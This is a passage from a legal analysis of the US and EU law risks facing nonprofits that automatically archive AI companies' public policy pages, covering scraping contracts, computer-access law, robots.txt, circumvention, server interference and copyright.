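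X relied on the same principle against Bright Data, an Israeli company that scrapes websites and sells the data. Bright Data had opened an X account in 2016, but said it had since closed the account and was no longer bound by X's terms. Judge Alsup of the Northern District of California held in May 2024 that closing the account made no difference, because Bright Data knew the terms and had accepted them by continuing to scrape. He added that *Berman* should protect many other visitors from being drawn into a contract with X, but not Bright Data, partly because it was a sophisticated business.

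A small tracker might therefore be better off if it follows only safety frameworks and has never opened the site's terms. This is an odd result, since a tracker that reads the terms is more likely to be bound by them. The defence is also fragile, because the company can end it by sending the tracker a letter that points out the terms.

### Whether the clause covers visits without an account

Even if a tracker has accepted a company's terms, they may not govern everything it does on the site. Meta sued Bright Data, which had held Facebook and Instagram accounts, for scraping data from both sites. In January 2024 Judge Chen, also of Northern California, ruled for Bright Data on the contract claim. He found that Meta's terms governed people's use of their accounts and didn't prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. He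 also rejected the argument that the ban on scraping still applied to Bright Data after it closed its accounts.

Meta then dropped the case and gave up its right to appeal. McCarthy writes in *Facebook Drops Anti-Scraping Lawsuit Against Bright Data* that the ruling surprised most lawyers in the field, and that Meta's decision not to appeal was even more surprising. Meta had kept a team of lawyers for years to pursue scrapers.

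Meta later changed its terms, and the version that took effect in January 2025 bans automated collection "regardless of whether" the visitor is logged in to Facebook. The new wording closes the gap that Chen found, and it is a good example for a tracker of how a few added words could decide a lawsuit. To use the ban against a logged-out visitor, Meta would still have to show that the visitor accepted it.

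Chen's ruling is most useful against terms that still resemble Meta's older ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms refer to associated websites, which makes the comparison uncertain. A tracker that relies on the ruling should run its software without any account and keep logs to prove it, since Meta lost partly because it couldn't prove that an account had been used for scraping. If a staff member has an account for other reasons, the software shouldn't share that person's browser or cookies.

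### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

Contract law is state law, copyright law is federal, and federal law prevails where the two conflict, a rule lawyers call preemption. A site owner whose terms forbid copying is using a contract to control something copyright law already regulates, so the defendant can argue that copyright law overrides the contract claim.

The Second Circuit accepted that argument in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a song lyrics website, forbade visitors to copy the lyrics and accused Google of showing its transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics. The court held that Genius's contract claim amounted to a claim to control copying, which the Copyright Act reserves for copyright owners. The decision was a summary order, which doesn't bind later courts.

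Many other courts disagree. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, traces their view to *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 ruling by the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois. On that view, a contract isn't equivalent to copyright because it binds only the people who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone. The Ninth Circuit has tended to side with the Seventh, so a tracker sued in New York would have a better argument than one sued in Chicago or San Francisco.

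In *X v. Bright Data*, Alsup asked whether enforcing X's contract rights would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act, rather than whether those rights were equivalent to copyright. He found that it would, for three reasons. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, which doesn't let it stop others from copying them, yet X was trying to stop everyone. Its terms would also have eliminated fair use, the rule that lets people copy protected work for some purposes without permission. And they would have given X control over material that Congress left free for all, such as user names and counts of likes. Alsup suggested that X could have asked for ownership of the posts, but would then have risked its legal immunity for what users write.

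This reasoning applies poorly to a policy tracker, because an AI company generally owns the copyright in its own safety framework and so isn't claiming a power that belongs to someone else. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) calls X's status as a non-exclusive licensee an important factor and describes the ruling as arguably a significant departure from many years of case law. Alsup's point about fair use applies better, because a ban on scraping would also prevent a tracker from quoting a policy to criticise it. The wording of the clause could matter too, since a promise not to copy a page looks much like copyright, while a promise not to fetch it with a program looks more like a rule about using a server.

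The later history of the case leaves the question open. X filed a new complaint, and Alsup ruled on it in November 2024 in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). He let X proceed with the part of its contract claim about unauthorised access, because X now alleged that Bright Data was impairing its servers, but held that copyright law still barred the part about copying data, according to *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2025). In April 2025 he let most of Bright Data's counterclaims go ahead. These accused X of using its terms to monopolise public data, partly for xAI's benefit, according to *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). Two months later the companies told the court that they had settled in principle, according to *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping*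 (MLex, 2025). An appeal is therefore unlikely, and Alsup's theory remains one trial judge's view.

### X's case against a watchdog

The case closest to a policy tracker's situation involves the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that publishes reports on social media. CCDH opened a Twitter account in 2019 and so accepted terms that prohibited scraping. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and, by CCDH's count, restored tens of thousands of banned accounts. In February 2023 CCDH published *Toxic Twitter*, which estimated that ten of those accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year from advertising. As the report disclosed, CCDH's researchers had collected 9,615 public tweets with SNScrape, a program that works through Twitter's own search function.

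X sued that July. It claimed that CCDH's publications had led advertisers to pause spending, and that it had lost "at least tens of millions of dollars". The suit also covered CCDH's use of a Dutch foundation's login to reach tweets held by Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

Breyer dismissed the whole case in March 2024. He struck out the contract claim under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets courts end weak lawsuits over public debate early. A defendant using the statute must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. Breyer held that CCDH had shown this because collecting the tweets was newsgathering, and because all the damages X sought depended on what CCDH had published. X's lawyers conceded at the hearing that they had not alleged any loss from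 the scraping alone.

X then had to show that it could probably win, and failed on the question of loss. Under California law, a party that breaks a contract owes only for losses that were foreseeable when the parties made the agreement. In 2019 nobody at CCDH could have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter and restore the accounts, or that a report about them would drive advertisers away. X replied that its terms included a warning that they might change. Breyer answered that this logic would make any change foreseeable. He also checked X's public list of previous terms. It showed one version in force from June 2022 to May 2023, so CCDH could not have accepted new terms between Musk's takeover and the report's publication.

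Breyer's other ground was the First Amendment's protection of free speech, under which a company can't use a contract claim to collect damages for harm to its reputation while avoiding the strict rules of defamation law. He distinguished X's losses from those Planned Parenthood recovered in a case against activists who had secretly filmed its staff. Planned Parenthood's losses were the cost of protecting its staff and preventing further infiltration, which it would have had to pay even if nobody had published the videos.

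X asked for permission to add losses of that kind. It cited dozens of staff hours, perhaps more than a hundred, spent investigating the scraping, tens of thousands of dollars or more spent on anti-scraping measures, and the load on its servers. Breyer refused because CCDH's report explained which tweets it had taken and how, which left little to investigate, and because a user in 2019 would not have expected a small search of public tweets to cause such losses. He concluded that the lawsuit was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

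Breyer did not decide whether CCDH's search counted as scraping, or whether a ban on scraping for research is contrary to public policy. In its *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed on appeal with civil liberties groups and the Knight First Amendment Institute, EFF mainly argues that such a ban is contrary to public policy. X says it brought a "vanilla breach of contract" claim for economic losses and that Breyer wrongly treated it as a defamation claim, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024).

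The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. Questions at a hearing are only a rough guide to the outcome. The case was still undecided on 4 December, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*.

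If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Breyer, his First Amendment ground would help policy trackers more than his point about foreseeability, because it doesn't depend on when a tracker opened its account. CCDH benefited on foreseeability because it had joined Twitter years before the events it wrote about. A group that opens an account in 2026 to publish what an AI company has deleted from its policies could hardly argue that bad publicity was unforeseeable. If the court reverses Breyer's refusal to let X add its investigation costs, companies could claim the cost of investigating a tracker as damages.

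Where the lawsuit is filed also matters. A defendant who wins under California's anti-SLAPP statute can usually recover legal fees. xAI's consumer terms send disputes to courts in Texas, which has a similar law, but the federal appeals court covering Texas held in 2019 that it doesn't apply in federal court. A nonprofit sued in federal court there might have to pay for a much longer case before a judge considered whether X or xAI had lost anything.

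A clause that forbids scraping can evidently deter research even if no court would award damages for breaking it. CCDH's case has already lasted more than three years. Breyer cited a survey of 167 researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of X had been cancelled, stalled or redirected. Over half of the respondents said they feared a lawsuit.

### What site owners have won

Bright Data won its ruling against Meta in January 2024, CCDH won in March, and Bright Data won again in May. Proskauer's *California Court Issues Another Noteworthy Decision Dismissing Breach of Contract* (2024) presents the three rulings together. The law firm had a stake in how they were presented because it represented Bright Data in two of the cases. Another Proskauer article (2024) describes the May ruling as a significant precedent against restrictions on public data. The November order has since narrowed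 the May ruling, and site owners have also won important cases.

hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. It is best known for persuading the Ninth Circuit that scraping public pages probably didn't break the federal law on computer access. It later lost on the contract. In November 2022 Judge Chen, who would rule against Meta fourteen months later, held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and by using contractors who set up fake accounts to view profiles. The next month hiQ agreed to a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent order to stop scraping LinkedIn and to destroy the data it had taken.

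Chen's two decisions are consistent because hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's agreement as a customer, and that agreement plainly banned scraping, whereas Meta's terms didn't clearly cover logged-out visitors. The $500,000 is a poor guide to what a tracker might owe, because hiQ agreed to it in a settlement and no court calculated LinkedIn's losses. An order to destroy data would harm an archive more than most fines would.

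Register.com also won an order against Verio. In 2021 a federal judge in Texas issued one against Kiwi, a Czech travel agency scraping Southwest Airlines' fares and reselling its tickets. Southwest had sent Kiwi letters about its terms, so Kiwi couldn't claim that it didn't know them.

Verio, Kiwi and hiQ all took data to make money, and Verio and Kiwi interfered with the site owners' dealings with their own customers. That made it easier for the owners to show harm that money couldn't repair, which American courts normally require before ordering someone to stop. An AI company would find it much harder to show such harm from a nonprofit that copies a document the company wants the public to read.

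Damages would be even harder to prove. Alsup noted that a breach without damage isn't actionable under California law, though a court may sometimes award a token sum. He also refused to assume that a scraper puts more load on a server than a person with a browser, since a scraper may fetch one file where a browser fetches dozens. LinkedIn told the courts in the hiQ case that it blocked about 95 million automated attempts a day, and a tracker that makes two requests a day would not be noticeable in that traffic.

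Companies can try to avoid the problem by fixing the damages in advance. In November 2024 X added a charge for anyone who breaches its terms by viewing or requesting more than a million posts within 24 hours, set at $15,000 per million posts. No policy tracker would come near that number. A company could set a lower threshold, but American courts generally refuse to enforce fixed sums that work as a penalty and bear no reasonable relation to the likely loss.

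### Europe

The main European ruling is *Ryanair v. PR Aviation*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in January 2015. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that compared airfares, using some data from Ryanair's site. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting terms that forbade automated extraction for commercial purposes. PR Aviation argued that EU law on databases gives every lawful user certain rights that a contract can't remove.

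The court held that those rights apply only to databases that the EU's database directive protects, either through copyright or through a special right for makers who invested heavily in them. If Ryanair's flight data had neither protection, the directive didn't limit what Ryanair could put in its terms. Awkwardly, this means the owner of an unprotected database may be freer to restrict its users by contract than the owner of a protected one.

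The ruling leaves national law to decide whether a contract that bans scraping is valid, including whether a visitor accepted it. PR Aviation had ticked a box to accept Ryanair's terms, so the case is of limited use against a tracker that reads an open page. Irish law could matter more, because several American technology companies serve Europeans through Irish subsidiaries. In 2010 Ireland's High Court held that a German booking site had accepted Ryanair's linked terms by using Ryanair's website, though the court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead in Ireland.

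A single safety framework is not much like a database, so *Ryanair* may not apply to it directly. Universities have separate protection under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer for scientific research. The directive also makes contract terms that forbid such copying unenforceable. The University of Bremen's collection of AI companies' terms probably qualifies for this protection. A campaign group that isn't a research organisation would need a different argument.

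### A nonprofit that saves one page twice a day

Suppose a California nonprofit saves a copy of an AI company's public usage policy twice a day. The nonprofit obeys robots.txt, has no account with the company, and publishes the differences between versions. The company's terms, linked at the bottom of the page, forbid scraping.

If nobody at the nonprofit has read those terms, it probably has no contract with the company. That conclusion is fairly firm in the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, though a more prominent link to the terms could change it. If the nonprofit also tracks the terms themselves, a court would probably find that it accepted them by continuing to visit the site. The Second Circuit's ruling and Alsup's both support that conclusion, and *Nguyen* and *Berman* don't rule it out. Whether the clause covers a visit without an account then depends on its wording. A tracker that obeys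 robots.txt doesn't breach Google's clause, but it probably does breach a clause like Meta's.

The company would still struggle to win anything. Two page requests a day cause no measurable loss, and Breyer's ruling would bar a claim for embarrassment caused by a published diff. The lack of a recoverable loss is the nonprofit's best defence, but it rests on trial court decisions, and the Ninth Circuit could rule differently. The copyright argument is much weaker because the company owns the policy.

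Suppose the nonprofit's director opens an account to try the company's chatbot and clicks to accept the terms. If the director did so on the nonprofit's behalf, there is almost certainly a contract, and the nonprofit may also have agreed to arbitration or to a court in another state. If the account is purely personal, the company would have to prove that the terms bind the nonprofit. Chen's reading of Meta's old terms would support treating the software's visits as outside the agreement as long as it doesn't log in. Alsup's view that knowledge alone is enough supports the opposite conclusion, so two judges of the same court could reach different results. If the software logs in to fetch the page, the nonprofit can't rely on Chen's reading.

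Finally, the company sends a letter that quotes the clause and tells the nonprofit to stop. From then on the nonprofit can't deny knowing the terms, and it needs a lawyer before the next scheduled visit. If it continues without an account, a court could treat each later visit as acceptance, as in Southwest's case against Kiwi. The letter might also make some losses foreseeable. If the company writes that it investigates every automated visit and states the cost, the nonprofit would find it harder to argue, as CCDH did, that nobody could have expected that cost. This last point is an inference from the rule on foreseeability and hasn't been tested on a tracker.

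Even then, large damages would be unlikely, and an order to stop would be the greater risk. The nonprofit could pause the software and have someone save the page by hand from a browser, which a ban on automated access doesn't forbid. The company may demand in its letter that this stop too, but none of the rulings above gives it a clear right to make a nonprofit stop reading its public policy.

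## Other laws a site owner could invoke

Even if a tracker never accepted a company's terms, the company could sue it for unauthorised access to a computer, circumvention of a technical lock, interference with a server, or copyright infringement. No AI company appears to have brought any of these claims against a policy tracker, so the guidance comes from disputes over job profiles, search results, auctions and books.

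### Computer-access law

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to deal with hacking. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. Violations can be crimes, and a company can also sue, but usually only if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year.

Researchers long feared that breaking a site's terms would make their access unauthorised, and therefore criminal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics who wanted to test job sites for discrimination planned to create fake profiles, which the sites' terms forbade, and asked a federal court in Washington whether they risked prosecution. The court held in March 2020 that breaching a public website's terms in this way doesn't violate the act. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the Supreme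 Court narrowed the act's scope a year later.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper purpose, because a person does so only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can make something off limits or whether a contract or policy can too. A company could therefore still argue that its terms put a page off limits to automated visitors.

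The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* is the best answer to that argument. LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop collecting public profiles, and a trial judge ordered LinkedIn in 2017 not to block it. In 2021 the Supreme Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's first decision upholding that order, but the Ninth Circuit upheld it again in April 2022, as Proskauer recounts. It reasoned that access can be "without authorization" only where a site requires permission, such as a password, and a public page does not. Because the ruling was preliminary, the court decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions, but judges have treated it as the leading authority on public pages.

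A tracker that reads a public safety framework without logging in therefore has strong legal support in California and the other western states, but less elsewhere. In *EF Cultural Travel v. Zefer* (2003), the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, suggested that the owner of a public website could withdraw authorisation from scrapers with an explicit statement. That suggestion fits poorly with *Van Buren*, but a company could still cite it. Prosecution is unlikely anywhere, since the Justice Department announced in May 2022 that it would generally not bring charges based only on a breach of a website's terms.

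Tracking pages behind a login carries more legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had given it permission. In March 2026, Judge Chesney relied on that case to bar Perplexity, an AI search company, from sending its shopping assistant into customers' Amazon accounts, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

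The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August, concluding that Perplexity did not itself "access" Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court treated Perplexity's individual users as having accessed them (ZwillGen, 2026). The ruling is of little use to a tracker whose own server requests the pages. It might help a project that gives volunteers a browser add-on to save documents from their own accounts, although the volunteers would still have to deal with the terms they had accepted.

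The $5,000 threshold is another obstacle for site owners. The Supreme Court indicated in *Van Buren* that the relevant losses are technological harms, such as corrupted files, so embarrassment over a published diff does not count. In January 2025 a judge in Delaware threw out a jury's verdict for Ryanair against Booking.com because the airline had not proved a loss of $5,000. If a well-funded airline couldn't prove that loss against a large commercial rival, an AI company would probably struggle to prove it from two page loads a day.

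A tracker that receives a threatening letter can also go to court before the site owner does. When 3taps, a data company, told LinkedIn that it intended to scrape public profiles, LinkedIn warned that its access would be unauthorised. 3taps then asked a judge to declare that the act didn't prohibit the scraping. In November 2022 the court refused to dismiss the case, Proskauer reports. Few volunteer projects could afford to bring such a case without free legal help.

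### Circumvention and robots.txt

Section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does so if a visitor ordinarily has to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Circumventing it means avoiding, bypassing, disabling or otherwise defeating it without that authority.

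Judge Stein of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled on 15 December 2025 that robots.txt does not meet the definition. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and Mashable, had alleged that OpenAI's crawler ignored the robots.txt files on Ziff Davis sites. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. He also held that ignoring such a request is not circumvention, because OpenAI had not disabled or broken anything.

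Ziff Davis tried to add further allegations that reputable operators program their crawlers to obey robots.txt, and that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on the file before reconfiguring its own crawler to ignore it. Three days after the first ruling, Stein held that the claim would fail even if these allegations were true, because robots.txt has no effect on a program unless the program's maker chooses to have it read and obey the file.

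An older case with unusual facts, *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), went the other way. A judge in Pennsylvania treated a robots.txt file as an access control because the file then stopped people from viewing a site's archived pages in the Wayback Machine. The judge stressed that this would not be true of every robots.txt file, and Stein distinguished the case on that basis.

Stein's ruling covers only section 1201. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the ruling leaves the most important questions about robots.txt unanswered. A company can require obedience to the file in its contract, as Google does. The file can also show that a tracker knew the owner objected to its visits. In Europe, the file may limit what copyright law allows the tracker to do.

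Unlike robots.txt, a script test keeps a program out whether or not the program's maker cooperates. The visitor's browser has to run the site's code and return an acceptable answer, which looks much more like applying "a process". A login requires information, in this case a password. Two lawsuits against SerpApi, a Texas company that sells Google's search results to other businesses, have tested the limits of this reasoning.

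Both suits concern SearchGuard, the system Google launched in January 2025 to keep automated programs out of its search results. It sends unfamiliar visitors a script to run and may show them a CAPTCHA. Google alleges that SerpApi disguised its programs as ordinary browsers, solved a challenge once, and passed the result to machines that had not solved it.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers, in California, dismissed Google's claims on 20 July 2026. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, she found that many search results contain no copyrighted material, so section 1201 doesn't protect them. Where results did include copyrighted images, Google had not shown that the images' owners had authorised SearchGuard. But she held that Google had adequately alleged circumvention, and she let it refile the claim about the images.

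A judge dismissed Google's scraping suit against SerpApi for the second time on 9 November. Google's amended complaint relied on its licence to use Reddit posts, agreements with two unnamed partners and its own privacy policy, and the judge found none of them sufficient, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Schwartz notes in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) that the judge did not rule the scraping lawful. She gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint again or lose the case for good.

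Reddit did better in New York, where it sued SerpApi and Perplexity over Reddit posts taken from Google's results. On 31 July 2026 Judge Engelmayer let most of Reddit's section 1201 claims proceed. He rejected the defendants' argument that SearchGuard couldn't control access to pages that anyone could read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that he compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors. He also found it plausible that Reddit had authorised Google to protect its posts, because Reddit had described the terms of their agreement in detail.

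Both judges were deciding whether the complaints could go ahead, not whether SerpApi had broken the law, and neither decision binds another court. They are still more worrying for a policy tracker than the two defeats for Google suggest. An AI company normally owns the copyright in its safety framework and chooses the firewall in front of it, so it wouldn't have the problems that defeated Google's case. Engelmayer held that an owner need only authorise access controls in general, not the particular one a defendant got round. A firewall's default setting might therefore be enough, even if nobody at the company had thought about trackers.

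Whether a tracker has circumvented an access measure would depend largely on how it got in. If it gives its real name, receives a 403 and stops, it has not circumvented anything. If it runs the site's script in a headless browser without disguising itself and the site lets it through, its operator can argue that it did what the measure required. If it responds to a refusal by identifying itself as Chrome and routing its requests through home internet connections, it would be doing what Google and Reddit accuse SerpApi of doing, though on a tiny scale.

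A tracker that logs in with its own valid password has not bypassed the login, although it has probably accepted the site's terms. Using someone else's password is riskier. A Manhattan judge held in *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004) that doing so was not circumvention, because the password worked as intended, but the same conduct could still violate the CFAA.

The damages make section 1201 the most dangerous of the four claims. A successful plaintiff can choose fixed damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving a loss. If a tracker bypassed a block twice a day for a year and each visit counted separately, the damages for a single page would total between $146,000 and $1,825,000. A court can reduce the damages if the violator had no reason to believe it was breaking the law, and must waive them if such a violator is a nonprofit library, archive or educational institution.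 A tracker that had received a warning letter would find it hard to show that it had no reason to believe this.

Fair use may not be a defence either, because courts disagree on whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement to be unlawful. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that it need not be, so a tracker in California could be liable for circumventing an access control to reach a policy, even if copying the policy was lawful.

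### Interference with servers

Many American states let owners sue someone who interferes with their movable property, a claim called trespass to chattels. Site owners have brought this claim over interference with their servers. The leading early case is *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), in which a company that compared online auctions was sending eBay about 100,000 requests a day, up to 1.53% of the requests eBay received. A federal judge in California ordered it to stop, partly because other companies would probably copy it otherwise, and their combined traffic could slow eBay's site.

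California's Supreme Court set a stricter rule in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff. Intel complained of lost working time, but the messages hadn't damaged its computers or slowed them down. The court held that Intel had no claim because the law requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system itself, and unwelcome content doesn't count as such harm.

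Site owners have accused commercial scrapers of causing such harm. Air Canada sued the operator of the flight search site Seats.aero in 2023, alleging that its collection of "vast amounts" of data had slowed the airline's site. Google alleges that SerpApi sends it hundreds of millions of queries a day, which Novaknown estimates to be 1.5% to 6.5% of Google's traffic.

A tracker puts a trivial load on a site by comparison. Loading a page in a headless browser may require a hundred files, so two loads a day would produce about 200 requests. Bidder's Edge was sending about 500 times as many a day in 2000, to servers far weaker than today's. A tracker that instead downloads a two-megabyte PDF twice a day uses less than 1.5 gigabytes a year, about as much as one film.

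The company could reply, as eBay did, that the court should consider what would happen if everyone did this. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument against Verio, whose daily queries about domain names would have encouraged competitors to do the same. The argument is much weaker for policy pages, because few organisations want to save them every day. Even a hundred trackers, each loading a page twice a day, would make only 200 daily visits.

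The more realistic danger is a fault in the tracker's software. A program that retries a failed request every second sends 86,400 requests a day, close to the number in the eBay case. An operator can prevent this by setting a daily limit for each site, and should keep request logs in case the company later blames the tracker for a slowdown.

### Copyright in the policy text

Copyright protects a safety framework even though the company publishes it for free. Anyone may report what the document commits the company to do, but the company owns the wording, and trackers work by copying all of it. In the United States, a tracker's defence would be fair use, which courts judge by the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the tracker copied, and the effect on the market for it.

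Private copies kept for comparison are easy to defend against a copyright claim. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit held that Google could scan millions of entire books without permission to build a search tool that showed only short extracts. A tracker also copies whole documents to create something the originals don't provide, a record of how they changed. Companies don't sell their old policies, so the copying doesn't reduce their sales.

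The legality of publishing complete copies is less certain, but two precedents help. A federal judge in Nevada held in *Field v. Google* (2006) that Google's public copies of web pages were fair use, partly because site owners could easily opt out. In *Swatch v. Bloomberg* (2014), the Second Circuit allowed Bloomberg to publish a full recording of a call between Swatch's executives and financial analysts. The executives' exact words had news value, and Swatch had no plan to sell the recording. A policy tracker can likewise argue that the exact words of a safety framework have news value and that the company has no plan to sell the document.

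The Supreme Court has since made courts look more closely at whether a copy serves the same purpose as the original. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation for licensing a portrait based on a photograph to a magazine, because the photographer also licensed her work to magazines. An archive's copy of last year's policy, which the company has taken down, should be easier to defend than a copy of the current policy, which serves the same purpose as the company's own page.

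Quotations and diffs are safer still. Copyright does not protect titles, names and other very short phrases. According to Loeb & Loeb, Engelmayer applied that rule to expressions of one to four words but not to extracts of several sentences. By that standard, a tracker can report that Meta deleted "match or" from its framework without copying anything copyright protects. Longer quotations need a fair use defence, and a tracker that quotes a clause to show how it changed has a strong one.

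A side-by-side comparison of two complete versions reproduces both documents, while a diff that shows only the changed sentences and a line or two around them may use less than a tenth of the text. A tracker that charges for comparisons has more reason to choose the shorter format, because a commercial purpose counts somewhat against fair use.

A lawsuit would also bring the company little money. The company would have to register its copyright before suing over an American work, and could claim damages set by statute only if it had registered before the copying began or within three months of publication. Otherwise it would have to prove that copying a free document caused it a loss. It might claim unjust enrichment instead, but Judges Stein and Engelmayer both dismissed such claims, ruling that federal copyright law overrides them.

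A cheaper option for the company is to send a takedown notice to the service that hosts the archive, such as GitHub. Hosts usually remove the material promptly because this protects them from liability. The tracker can object, and the host then normally restores the files within 14 business days unless the company sues. The Ninth Circuit held in *Lenz v. Universal* (2015) that a company must consider fair use before sending a notice, but a careless notice could still take a public archive offline for weeks.

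European law has no general fair use defence, but the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits copying for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse digital text for information such as patterns and trends. Comparing versions of a policy very probably qualifies. Under Article 3, research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may make such copies and store them securely so that others can verify the results. Copyright owners can't opt out of this exception.

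Article 4 lets anyone mine text for any purpose unless the copyright owner opts out. For material online, the opt-out must be machine-readable, and a robots.txt rule may be enough. EFF opposes robots.txt preference signals, and this is one way they could gain legal force. A disallow rule is only a request in the United States, but it might remove a European campaign group's permission to copy the page. The University of Bremen could still copy it under Article 3.

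Neither article permits a tracker to publish what it copies. To publish excerpts, it would normally rely on the separate right to quote published works for criticism or review, which requires it to name the source and quote no more than it needs. A diff of a few clauses easily meets those conditions, but a public archive of complete policies probably doesn't. The tracker could also argue that some policies are too formulaic for copyright. In *Funke Medien* (2019), which concerned leaked German military reports, the EU's Court of Justice said that purely informative documents may lack the creative choices that copyright requires. The argument would be stronger for a standard privacy notice than for a long, discursive safety framework.

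The table applies the four claims to someone who saves a public policy page twice a day. "Decided" means a court has ruled on the main point, though never in a case about a policy tracker. "Inference" means the answer comes from the wording of a law or from cases with different facts.

| Claim | Open page | Robots.txt refusal | Technical block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer access (US) | Decided: probably no violation under *hiQ*, a preliminary ruling in the Ninth Circuit | Inference: the same, because the page is still public | Decided for logins: continuing after a warning can be a violation under *Power Ventures*. Inference for script tests on public pages: probably no violation in the Ninth Circuit |
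| Circumvention (US) | Inference: no claim, because there is nothing to circumvent | Decided: no claim, according to one trial judge in *OpenAI* | Decided at an early stage in *Reddit*: disguising a program to pass a script test can support a claim. Inference: an AI company's own policy would be easier to protect than search results |
| Interference with servers (US) | Decided: the owner must show harm to its system, under *Hamidi* in California. Inference: two loads a day cause none | Inference: the same, though the visits are clearly unwelcome | Inference: the same, unless attempts to get in overload the server |
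| Copyright, United States | Inference: private copies, quotations and short diffs are probably fair use; complete public copies are less certain | Inference: little change | Inference: the copy may be fair use even if getting it was unlawful |
| Copyright, European Union | Inference: mining is allowed, but publication must fit the right to quote | Inference: research organisations may continue; others may lose permission | Inference: a tracker that defeats the block may lack the lawful access that both exceptions require |

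## How to get a blocked page lawfully, and what the law makes companies publish

A tracker whose program is blocked shouldn't disguise it, because that could turn harmless copying into a legal problem. The tracker has several lawful ways to get the page, and the law requires companies to publish some of the documents it wants. But none of the laws on safety frameworks requires a company to let a program read those documents.

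### What to do after a refusal

The easiest step is for the operator to check the tracker's own behaviour. If the server replied with code 429, the tracker should wait as long as the reply specifies and space out its visits, though slowing down won't help if the site refuses the first request. The tracker should also identify itself by name in its requests and link to a page that explains what it collects, how often, and whom to contact. This takes an afternoon to set up and helps a site owner distinguish the tracker from a crawler that collects training data. However, an automatic firewall may ignore the explanation, and an owner who dislikes the tracker can then block it by name.

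The operator can then ask the company for access. An email that lists the pages, the number of daily visits, and the program's name and network address gives an administrator enough to write an exception. Written permission is also good legal protection, since terms like Anthropic's allow automated access that the company has explicitly approved. However, the company may never reply, and a refusal is worse than silence because the operator can no longer claim not to know that the company objects. The company could also withdraw permission after an embarrassing report, so the operator should publish which captures depend on permission.

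If many of the blocked sites use the same firewall vendor, registering with the vendor's verified-visitor scheme may be worth the paperwork, because one approval can unblock dozens of sites. Approval doesn't guarantee access, however. After Cloudflare accepted the feed service Open RSS, the service still had to ask what its new status meant, and some sites kept blocking it.

The company may also offer the same text in a form that programs can fetch more easily, such as a PDF or a file in a code repository. Setting up a second source takes little work, but the company decides what goes into it. A news feed contains only what the company chose to announce, so a tracker that relies on one will miss unannounced revisions. A PDF can lag behind the web page, so someone should occasionally compare the two.

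Saving pages by hand works on most sites that block automated downloads. At two minutes a page, fifty documents take an hour and forty minutes each round, so a small team might save only the most important ones this way. Whoever does it should log out of any account, save the complete file instead of a screenshot, note the time, and compute the file's hash the same day.

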